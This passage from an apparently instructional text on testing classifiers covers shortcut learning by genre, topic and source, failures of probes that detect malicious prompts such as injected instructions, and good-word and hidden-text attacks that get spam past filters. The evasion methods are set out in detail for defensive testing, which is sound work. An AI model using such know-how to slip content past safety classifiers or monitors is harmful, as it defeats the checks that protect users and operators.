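On the lengthened chatbot answers, sharpening lowered the false alarm rate on both sets, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The procedure never changes an "unsafe" answer to "safe", so the rate probably fell because the benchmark counts an unreadable answer to a safe text as a false alarm, and the second run sometimes replaced such an answer with a readable "safe".

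Both repairs require more computation. With windows, the models processed 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single ordinary run on 256-word texts, and 2.9 times as many on 32,768-word texts. With sharpening, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 1.8 over the same lengths. Both repairs run the model again on texts that the first run didn't flag, and windows also repeat the model's instructions for every piece.

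The routing table adds little. For separate windows, a single fixed setting raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8% to 82.2%, and the full procedure raised it to 83.6%. An operator could therefore start with one window size and check the false alarm rate on their own safe documents before building anything more complex. Short texts are better left whole, because at 256 words none of the four window sizes matched the original models' average F1.

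## Testing for reliance on genre, topic and source

Splitting a long email into windows reduces dilution, but it can't correct a classifier that has learned to associate newsletters with legitimate email, because the window containing the fraud may still look like part of a newsletter. Detecting this reliance on genre requires different tests.

### Genre, topic, register and source

A genre is a kind of text, such as a news report, a sermon or a recipe. Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze, in *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, define it as a widely recognised class of texts that share a purpose and some features of form. Editorials are a genre under this definition, but persuasive texts as a whole are not, because they include sermons, advertisements and prayers, which have no common form.

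Topic is what a text is about. Register is how formal its language is. Source is where the text came from, such as a website, a publisher or a research dataset. It often leaves traces, such as a standard footer, a particular layout or scanning errors. For the gardening club's email, the genre is newsletter, the topic is gardening, the register is friendly, and the source is the club's mailing software.

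A program can recognise genre from very simple features. Kessler and colleagues trained classifiers on 402 American texts and tested them on 97 others. They used 55 measures that required no grammatical analysis, such as counts of question marks, capitalised words and terms of address like "Mr.". Average accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 77.5% for measures that did require it. A toxicity classifier could therefore learn to recognise genre long before it learned anything subtle about abuse.

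### How a classifier comes to rely on genre

Suppose a training set has 10,000 toxic texts and 10,000 harmless ones, distributed like this:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| News articles | 1,000 | 9,000 |

A classifier that labels every forum post toxic and every news article harmless classifies 18,000 of the 20,000 texts correctly, or 90%. On a new collection in which half the texts in each genre are toxic, its accuracy falls to 50%.

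Most classifiers also use the content. By Bayes' rule, a passage being a forum post multiplies its odds of toxicity by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the log-odds. Being a news article subtracts 2.2. If the words of a toxic news article add 2.0 to the log-odds, the total is −0.2, so the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at 45% and doesn't flag it. A harmless forum post whose words subtract 2.0 has a total of +0.2, so the classifier flags it.

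Using genre improves the classifier's accuracy very little on texts like the training set. Suppose the content evidence is always +2.0 or −2.0 and is right 88% of the time, as those log-odds imply. Adding genre raises accuracy on those texts to 90%, because genre then decides every case. On the new collection, the classifier that uses genre is right 50% of the time, while one that used only content would still be right 88% of the time.

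When genre is linked to the label in the training texts, training favours relying on genre because doing so lowers the loss. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Ordinary testing doesn't expose a shortcut, because test texts chosen at random from the same collection have the same link.

### Toxicity scores for old books and newspapers

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report trying a ready-made toxicity classifier, developed for modern web text, to filter historical texts before training language models on them. The classifier gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to an old account of a man who attacked his mother with a razor, 0.99 to a Bible passage about food laws and tithes, and 0.97 to French inscriptions from church bells, which were mostly in capitals and full of scanning errors.

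The researchers chose these examples from the texts with the highest scores, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The cause is also uncertain. The razor attack is violent, and a classifier may be reacting to that rather than to the literary style. The Bible passage is better evidence that style matters because it describes no violence. The researchers suspect its archaic language, which could be tested by scoring the same passage in modern English.

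They responded by training a new classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 passages of historical text. Its weighted accuracy, a measure meant to allow for the rarity of toxic passages, was between 70% and 75% for each of five kinds of toxicity. But the language model Llama 3.1 supplied the labels for both training and testing, and people annotated only 15 passages. Llama was very sensitive to descriptions of violence. Celadon may have learned the same sensitivity, and any errors it shared with Llama would have been scored as correct.

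### False alarms by genre in Russian texts

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem with genre, and a false alarm can lead to an accusation against the writer. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, measured the problem on 803 Russian texts that people published before 2022 and 1,079 texts from four language models. One of the detectors was a logistic regression with 22 features, mainly of style. Kirichenko trained it on 18 different splits of the collection, each holding out a group such as a topic, genre or source. The table covers the human-written genres that appeared in every test.

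| Human-written texts | Number in the collection | Median false alarm rate | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 167 | 6.6% | 4.2% and 52.1% |
| Translations | 73 | 3.4% | 1.4% and 12.3% |
| News | 152 | 1.3% | 0% and 6.6% |

The median for scientific articles corresponds to 11 texts, and the median for news to 2. The detector wrongly flagged the most scientific articles, about half, when Kirichenko held out marketing texts written for search engines. This is probably because that was the only genre with both human and machine examples, so without it the detector could predict a training text's label from its genre alone.

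The figures can't show whether the detector reacts to scientific writing or to formal language, because all the scientific articles in the collection, and no other texts, were labelled "formal register". Separating the two would require informal texts about science and formal texts of other kinds. Even within news, the median false alarm rate was 3.3% for one source and zero for the other two.

Kirichenko also trained a classifier whose only input was the name of the source. Its median AUC was 1.0, the maximum, so the 22-feature detector's AUC of 0.997 does not prove that it had learned to recognise machine writing. At the standard threshold, the source-only classifier typically flagged every human text from a source that was new to it. Its AUC could still be 1.0 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the human texts scored below the machine ones, though above the threshold.

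Formatting is one sign of a text's source. In one machine-written document, Kirichenko removed the symbols that marked bold type. The cleaned text did not change, but the software counted no bold fragments instead of 76 and treated some former headings as ordinary prose. In six versions of the detector, the estimated probability of machine writing fell from at least 97% to between 3% and 23%.

### Training on one genre and testing on another

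The Russian collection does not separate genre from source, but a German fan-fiction website has several genres in one source. Its users write stories, reviews of other people's stories, and forum posts. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) uses these texts to test authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. To make topic less useful as a clue, the researchers chose two reviews of different stories and two forum posts from different threads for each author.

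Their best system was Gemma 4, a Google language model, which they had trained further for the task. When trained on reviews, it had an F1 of 0.89 on pairs of reviews. Training it on stories or forum posts instead lowered this by about 0.2. The resulting score was little better than the 0.67 a system would get by always answering "same author", since half of the pairs had the same author.

Stories are much longer than reviews, so Kiefer and colleagues repeated the tests with 500-word texts and equal numbers of pairs. Reviews remained the easiest genre, with a best F1 of 0.86 against 0.74 for the other two, so differences in length and quantity do not explain why some genres are harder. The repeated tests are weaker evidence about the loss from changing genre, because all the systems transferred worse in them, probably from having fewer training pairs.

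They also calculated which of more than 4,000 features of style stay the same when an author changes genre:

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres) / (variation between authors)

A feature has positive stability if it differs more between authors than between genres within one author's writing. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of the features had positive stability, but between reviews and stories only 48% did. The lists of the most and least stable features also changed with the pair of genres, overlapping by as little as 2% and never by more than 43%. Someone building a classifier therefore can't expect one list of safe features to work for every genre.

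### Topic shortcuts in prompted language models

A prompted language model can learn a shortcut from the few examples in its prompt. If the examples of human writing are about travel and the machine-written ones are about finance, the model may classify new texts by topic. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, measured this effect with five-example prompts on 25 topics. For each topic, the models classified the same ten texts twice, once after examples on that topic and once after examples on other topics.

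They then tried two changes to the prompt for the off-topic examples. For detecting machine-written text, the simple version just told the model not to use topic. The detailed version told it to consider features such as tone and sentence structure, to ignore topic and length, and to use criteria that would work for any topic. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models.

| Task and model | On-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic, simple instruction | Off-topic, detailed instruction |
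|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text, GPT-4o | 82.8% | 65.2% | 68.4% | 85.2% |
| Machine-written text, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6% | 73.2% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| Genre, GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Genre, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 82.0% |

The detailed instruction recovered all of GPT-4o's loss in detecting machine-written text, but only about a third of its loss in recognising genre. It had a smaller effect on older models. GPT-3.5 was 64.8% accurate at detecting machine-written text with either kind of example, and the detailed instruction raised this only to 66.0%.

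The published results don't include the detailed prompt with on-topic examples, so part of the gain may come from better instructions in general. If that prompt would also have raised the on-topic scores, some of the gap between topics remains. Each percentage is based on 250 texts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but an operator can repeat the test cheaply, since the whole study cost about 200 dollars in fees.

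### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often build a classifier's training set by combining many public datasets, some of which contain only one label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied how this affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email to take control of an AI assistant. Fomin used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

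The usual test divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. In three other language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

For some datasets, accuracy fell much further. The table's first results column comes from each dataset's official test set, and the second from a separate sample of the same dataset.

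| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training includes the dataset | Accuracy when training leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron business emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav, mixed prompts | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard, mixed prompts | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so the first row means that the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Someone who relied on the ordinary test and then used the probe at a company with unfamiliar email habits could get about twenty times as many false alarms as expected. Accuracy also fell on datasets with both labels, so single-label datasets are not the only cause of the drop.

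Shortcuts may not account for the whole fall. Leaving out a dataset removes both its formatting and its examples of a particular kind of attack from training, and even a classifier that used no shortcuts could miss an attack unlike any it had trained on. The overall AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Some of the lost AUC may therefore come from scores that are too high or too low for a whole dataset, even if the classifier ranks the examples within that dataset well.

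Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. Two of the datasets contain similar, plain harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when the whole category was left out. Testers should hold out closely related sources together.

### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts directly, using a sparse autoencoder. This network makes a model's activations easier to interpret by converting them into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier given these features could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

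Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the malicious-prompt classifier depended on a single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, then

retention rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.1. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 in Llama, and 22 (44%) in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

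The proposed filter uses retention to clean up explanations of the classifier's decisions. Normally, a feature's contribution is its activation zⱼ multiplied by its weight. The filter multiplies this by retention as well:

filtered contribution = zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ

The filter changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. It doesn't change the score or the label, so it gives false alarms a different explanation but doesn't correct them. Fomin's evidence that the filter works is that the features it moved down had an average retention of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for those it moved up, but the formula more or less guarantees such a difference. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

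### A procedure for finding shortcuts

The tester should first count the training texts by genre and label, in a table like the one for forum posts and news, and then do the same for topic and source. An empty cell is the most serious warning, because the training set then has no example that contradicts the shortcut. The tester should also train a classifier on the genre or source alone, as Kirichenko did. If this classifier does nearly as well as the full one, an ordinary test score is little evidence that the full classifier uses content.

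To test for reliance on source, the tester can hold out whole sources, training without one source, testing on it, and repeating this for each source. The tester has to set the threshold on the training sources, since an operator facing a new source would have no labelled texts for adjusting it. Each round takes minutes with a small linear classifier, but with a large network the tester may be able to run only a few rounds, and should then hold out the sources that differ most from one another.

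**Rewriting the same content in another genre** separates style from content, which holding out a source can't do. The tester could rewrite the mailbox fraud as a newsletter item, a formal letter and a chat message, and do the same with harmless emails. People then check that each rewrite still deserves its label. If fraudulent and harmless texts both lose about 2 points of log-odds as newsletters, the classifier is lowering its score for the genre. If only the frauds lose points, the rewriting may have removed some of the evidence.

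Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran a large-scale test of this kind in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They had a language model rewrite reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and short texts expressing emotions, in either formal or casual language. In the training set of reviews, every five-star review was formal, every one-star review was casual, and the ratings in between were mixed. One test set had the same pattern and another reversed it. The encoder BERT predicted the correct star rating for 61% of reviews in the first test set and 42% in the second. On the emotion texts, its accuracy fell from 89% to 30%. The drops were similar or larger when the two styles were imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway.

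The reversed test is harsher than most real changes because the style now points to the wrong answer instead of carrying no information. Rewriting a text can also change its correct label. Zhou and colleagues checked samples by hand and with GPT-4o, but they acknowledge that a lukewarm review might become more positive or negative. They rewrote both the formal and the casual versions, which is a sensible precaution because a language model leaves traces of its own style, and comparing a rewritten text with an untouched original would also measure the effect of those traces.

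The tester should report recall and the false alarm rate for every genre, along with the number of texts, because a false alarm rate can be 3.8% overall but 6.6% for one group of writers. Rates from small groups are uncertain. If a detector flags none of 73 translations, its true false alarm rate on translations could still be as high as about 4%.

### Balancing the training data

If every genre has the same mixture of labels, genre alone no longer predicts the label and the 2.2 log-odds fall to zero. In the example above, the builder could keep only 1,000 texts from each cell of the table, but this discards 16,000 of the 20,000 texts. If enough suitable texts exist, the builder could instead keep all 20,000 and collect 8,000 more toxic news articles and 8,000 more harmless forum posts.

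Partially balancing the training set also helps. When Zhou and colleagues weakened the link between style and label, the gap between their two test sets shrank in most cases, for both small and large models.

Varied training data seems to help even when there is no more of it. Kiefer and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of all their genres and combinations of genres. This model beat those trained for each combination, including one for stories and forum posts that had slightly more training data (about 32,600 pairs in the full set, against 30,000 in the mixture). On pairs made up of a review and a forum post, its F1 was 0.77, almost equal to the best result on pairs of forum posts. However, models trained only on reviews or only on stories were still better on those genres.

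### Choosing harder examples

Builders can also choose examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, did this for a system that searches a large collection for other texts by the same author. In training, they paired the two texts by each author that differed most in topic, and they grouped authors who had written about similar topics. The system therefore had to match an author's texts across different topics and tell apart different authors' texts on similar topics.

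The system succeeded if at least one of its top eight results was by the right author. Grouping similar authors together and pairing dissimilar texts by the same author raised the success rate across genres from 22.5% to 36.7%. A version that kept the grouping but paired texts at random reached 31.1%, so the grouping accounts for more of the gain than the pairing. Pairing dissimilar texts also excluded about half of the 413,000 authors, who had no two texts that were different enough, and lowered the success rate within a single genre to 66.4%, compared with 71.3% for random pairs.

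The equivalent for the email filter would be to train it on fraudulent newsletters alongside honest ones, and on frauds about many subjects. Fincke and Boschee didn't test such a filter, but the principle doesn't depend on the task.

### Training on rewrites

If a training set has few toxic news articles, a language model could produce more by rewriting toxic forum posts as news. Each post and its rewrite would share a label but differ in genre, so training on both should make a classifier rely less on genre. The support for this is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues used their rewrites to create shortcuts rather than to remove them. It comes from the finding that shortcuts do less harm when they are more weakly linked to the label.

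They also found rewriting too slow to apply to their entire datasets, and long texts risked losing their endings. If a builder rewrites only the missing kinds of text, so that all the toxic news articles are machine-rewritten and all the harmless ones are originals, the classifier can learn to recognise the rewriting model. Some harmless forum posts should therefore go through the same process.

### Reweighting

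Reweighting keeps all the texts but makes the rare combinations count for more. In the forum example, each toxic news article and each harmless forum post would count nine times. All four cells then have equal influence, but the classifier depends heavily on 2,000 texts. The 20,000 texts are worth only about 7,200 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Mislabelled texts among the rare combinations would also do nine times the harm.

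Zhou and colleagues tested one method of this kind and two others meant to resist shortcuts. AFR retrains BERT's last layer with extra weight on examples that go against the usual pattern. A2R and CR try to pick out the words or sentences responsible for the label and classify the text from those alone. The table gives the F1, averaged over the labels, for formal and casual rewrites.

| Method | Reviews, same pattern | Reviews, reversed | Emotions, same pattern | Emotions, reversed |
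|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| AFR | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| A2R | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| CR | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

AFR hardly differed from BERT. One likely reason is that the training set contained no casual five-star or formal one-star reviews for it to give extra weight to. CR had the smallest gaps between the normal and reversed tests, but on reviews this was mostly because it did worse on the normal test, where the pattern matched the training data. On emotions, it gained 8 points on the reversed test but lost 22 on the normal one. Comparing only the size of the gap would therefore overrate CR.

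Fomin's attempts at reweighting also failed. Giving smaller datasets more weight lowered the result on held-out datasets by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing the labels made almost no difference. Eleven of the 17 datasets had only one label, and reweighting cannot add examples that the collection lacks, such as malicious Enron emails.

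### Removing features

Information about the source is usually spread over many features, so deleting the features that reveal genre or source may not remove it. When Fomin deleted the 14 dataset-dependent features from the Llama classifier, the average AUC on datasets with both labels changed by only 0.1 points. Other features evidently supplied much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these 14 features cause the fall on held-out datasets. Deleting the 22 features found in Gemma improved the result by 0.7 points, the best of the seven remedies in the study.

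A more thorough method removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the overall result by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry some of the evidence of an attack, so removing them loses some of that evidence. Training the network so that the dataset was harder to identify gained 0.4 points, but the results varied between runs.

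In the authorship search, Fincke and Boschee removed topic words by replacing every content word with its part of speech, so that "the garden looks lovely" would become something like "the noun verb adjective". This similarly lowered the success rate, from 22.5% to 19.9% across genres and from 57.0% to 45.9% within one genre. An author's choice of words is part of their style, so the method removed useful evidence along with the topic, just as it would remove the request for a password in a fraud filter.

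### When genre is legitimate evidence

Genre sometimes affects the correct label. If a labelling rule exempts threats quoted in news reports, signs that a passage is a news report are evidence that the exemption applies. Rewriting such a report as a forum post may change the correct label, and if it does, the tester should list the rewrite among the edits that must change the classifier's answer.

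Genre can also be useful when the rule never mentions it, because some genres really do contain more positives. If 90% of the posts in one forum are toxic and this is likely to continue, ignoring the fact costs accuracy. In the worked example, the cost was 2 points. The operator can keep this information separate from the classifier by training on data that is balanced within each genre, then adding the local odds:

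score = log-odds from the content + ln(toxic share / harmless share in this genre)

For the forum, the second term is again ln 9, or 2.2, but now the operator can see it and change it. If moderators clean up the forum until only half of its posts are toxic, the operator can set the term to zero without retraining the classifier.

The added term is safest when it depends on something the sender can't easily choose, such as the section of a website where a post appeared, rather than a newsletter's masthead, which anyone can paste in. The term also means that two people can write the same words and get different decisions because of where they wrote them. That may be acceptable for deciding which posts a moderator reads first. It is much harder to defend when someone uses a detector to accuse a student of using a machine, since the student would need stronger evidence of innocence merely because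 the assignment called for formal prose.

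## Testing against people who add text to escape a filter

An email can include a newsletter's masthead for innocent reasons, but a spammer can also paste one in to get past the filter. The insertion tests described earlier use neutral filler, so they don't measure how a filter performs against someone who chooses words for their effect on the score. Researchers have documented this problem longest in email spam, with published experiments since at least 2004.

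### How good words cancel the evidence

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, which have negative scores, until the filter lets the message through.

Suppose a message has a log-odds score of +12, a 99.9994% probability of spam, and the filter flags anything above zero. The spammer adds words that are each about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and therefore score −0.8. With n of these words,

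score = 12 − 0.8n

After 14 words the score is +0.8, and the filter still flags the message. The 15th word brings the score to zero, and the message gets through with its advertisement unchanged. If the operator had set the threshold at +4 to protect legitimate mail, 10 words would have been enough.

Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that the spam filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repetitions of a word within a message, while POPFile counted every one. In a filter like POPFile, repeating one word 15 times could lower the spam score as much as adding 15 different words.

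In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which for two labels is the same as logistic regression. The training set was about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and the test set was 10,000 later ones. They set both thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 10%, which is high partly because users had mislabelled some messages. They then calculated how many added words would bring the median blocked spam message down to the threshold, so that half of the blocked spam would get through.

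| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages sent | Logistic regression: words needed | Logistic regression: test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 0 | 845 | 0 |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
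| With feedback, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| With feedback, best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

For words chosen without feedback, the table gives the result for the most effective of four public text collections. To choose words with feedback, a spammer sends test messages and checks which ones the filter blocks, which requires an account that the filter protects. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spam emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

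Before any attack, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it relied more heavily on a few words, and its strongest good word counted almost five times as much as the strongest one in naive Bayes. Someone who compared the filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one that was easier for an attacker with feedback to evade. Penalising large weights more heavily in training raised the number of words an attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but logistic regression remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

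### What retraining changes, and what it costs

A good word stops helping spammers if they overuse it and the filter is retrained. Suppose a word occurs in 4% of legitimate mail and 1.8% of spam, which gives it a score of ln(1.8/4), or −0.8. If spammers add it to 10% of their messages at random, it occurs in 11.6% of spam. After retraining, its score is ln(11.6/4), or about +1.07. Fifteen such words then add 16 to a message's score instead of subtracting 12. Adding the word to about 2.2% of spam would have been enough to make it neutral.

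Retraining also raises the scores of legitimate emails that contain these words. Each word's score has risen by 1.87, so an email with four of them scores about 7.5 higher. If it scored −6 before retraining, it now scores +1.5, and the filter flags it.

Bhowmick and Hazarika's review, *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), describes the same side effect. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports two tests in which adding common words to spam lowered a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. In the first test, legitimate messages therefore rose from 16 to 33 of every 100 flagged. The researchers suggested ignoring common words or moving their scores towards zero. This prevents both the evasion and the false alarms, but the filter loses whatever real evidence those words provided.

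Lowd and Meek found that retraining worked very well against word lists chosen with feedback. Before retraining, adding up to 100 words to each spam message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% or 87% for naive Bayes, depending on the list, and by more than 99% for logistic regression. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, with words added to the spam, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more.

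This result is probably optimistic, because Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight that worked best on the test data. They also give no separate false alarm rate for the retrained filters. Retraining helps only while the operator can do it faster than spammers find new words.

### The same additions against two filters

A year earlier, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had tested identical additions on two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took one very short spam message, which both filters caught, and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. SpamBayes can answer "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure", and it gave these answers:

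| Words added | Dictionary words: unsure | Dictionary words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

CRM114 flagged every version, and adding common words moved its typical score slightly further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggest that these words may have formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam.

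The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the filters also differed in their training. SpamBayes learned from all 6,000 training messages, while CRM114 learned only from those it got wrong. A single short message is also a weak basis for ranking filters, because it contains little evidence for the added words to cancel. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped somewhat, reducing the number of versions it labelled legitimate from 943 to 735 when 100 common words were added.

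Adding dictionary words to spam helped it get past SpamBayes, but Lowd and Meek found that it made messages look more like spam to the filters they tested. The training mail may explain the difference. Many spammers were already adding random words by the time of their study, so a filter trained on enough of that spam would treat an unusual word as a sign of spam.

### Neural and language-model filters

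Later filters process word order, which might make them harder to mislead with a list of unrelated words. Tang and Li tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), using versions of GPT-2 and BERT that they had trained further as spam filters. They used a simpler classifier to find good words, then added either the bare words or a sentence containing them at different places in each spam message. The table shows the share of spam the filters missed in the larger collection, which includes business emails from Enron.

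| Where the text was added | GPT-2, words | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, words | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| At the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| At the end | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to early text influencing how a language model processes the rest. But their software cut off every email after 32 tokens. The added text was full of rare names, which take several tokens each, so placing it at the start could have caused most or all of the spam to be cut off. When placed at the end, the added text would usually have been cut off instead. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the good words from the effect of truncation. Repeating it with BERT's full limit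 of 512 tokens, or with neutral text of the same length, would show how much the words matter.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared adding sentences to a message with changing its existing words and characters. They used the scores of one filter, an LSTM recurrent network, to choose which words to change, then tested the altered messages on that filter and others. The table gives the share of spam missed, based on the paper's counts, where missed spam is labelled "false positives".

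| Filter | No change | Legitimate sentence added | Selected words deleted | Characters inserted in selected words | Selected words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 2.8% | 71.9% | 73.8% | 7.0% |
| LSTM with attention | 1.0% | 8.4% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 4.9% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 1.1% | 18.3% | 42.3% | 42.8% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 5.1% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 5.3% |
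| DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 5.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% | 73.3% | 10.5% |

The table leaves out a sixth filter because its published counts are inconsistent. In those counts, adding a legitimate sentence to spam changed the results only for legitimate mail.

Removing or disguising evidence did far more damage here than adding one legitimate sentence. But the changes differed in size, and a longer addition might have done more. Deleting the words that advertise a product may also leave a message that no longer advertises it. Inserting characters into those words is a more realistic threat, because a person can often still recognise them.

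Hotoğlu and colleagues also added a spam sentence to legitimate emails. The transformer then flagged 85% of these emails as spam, and the LSTM flagged 26%. The researchers count these flags as errors, but they would be correct under a rule that one spam passage makes an email spam.

### What spammers do in practice

These experiments show what spammers could do, but not how often they do it. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), Betts, Biddle and colleagues looked for text hidden from the recipient in real spam sent to decoy addresses between 2003 and 2018. They extracted the words from each email's code, roughly as a filter might. They then displayed the email as a recipient would have seen it and used text recognition to list the visible words. A person examined the differences between the two sets of words in a sample of 984 emails.

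Hidden text appeared in 370 of the emails. Of these, 214 contained hidden paragraphs, including passages from books and websites. In 186, hidden characters broke up words typical of spam, and 23, all from 2011 or earlier, had hidden words inserted into sentences. Some emails used more than one of these methods. Senders usually hid the text by giving it nearly the same colour as the background, often in a tiny font.

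The 370 emails are 38% of the sample, but that share can't be applied to spam in general because the researchers deliberately chose emails with a range of years, lengths and degrees of mismatch between the two word lists. They also left out emails with no formatting code, which can't hide text this way and made up 60% of the archive for those years. The archive doesn't record which messages would have got past a filter, so the study shows that spammers used hidden filler but not how well it worked.

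A filter can avoid much of this problem by classifying only the text that the recipient will see. It can also treat a mismatch as evidence. Betts and colleagues measured mismatch as

1 − (words in both lists) / (words in either list)

If an email shows 30 distinct words and hides 30 others, the result is 0.5. Emails with hidden text averaged 0.22. The rest averaged 0.07, because of differences from sources such as text recognition errors. Betts and colleagues think that text recognition may be too slow for filtering live mail. Comparing the lists also doesn't detect filler that the sender leaves visible.

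### Stating what the adversary knows and can change

A filter's recall under attack means little unless the tester also reports what kind of attacker it faced. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, set out a procedure for this, which for a spam filter works as follows:

1. Describe the adversary. The description covers their goal, what they know (the training data, the features, the type of classifier, its weights, or only its answers to test messages) and what they can change.
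2. Decide how much of the spam they alter, and whether they can also influence the training data.
3. Build the test set by making the most damaging changes to each of those messages that the adversary's knowledge and budget allow. Leave legitimate mail alone.
4. Measure detection, then repeat with larger budgets and plot detection against the number of words changed.

For a linear filter that records only whether each word is present, the worst case is easy to calculate. Each change adds a good word or disguises a spam word, which lowers the score by the size of that word's weight. An adversary who knows the weights makes the largest changes first. If a message has a score of +12 and the five most effective changes are worth 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, changing five words can't lower its score below +2, so a filter with a threshold of zero will still catch it.

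Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. They trained both on 10,000 emails, tested them on the next 10,000, and assumed an adversary who knew every weight. They scored detection with a measure based on recall at all false alarm rates up to 10%. With no words changed, the two filters performed very similarly, whether they used 1,000 or 20,000 words as features. As more words were changed, detection fell for every version and reached zero between 30 and 50 words.

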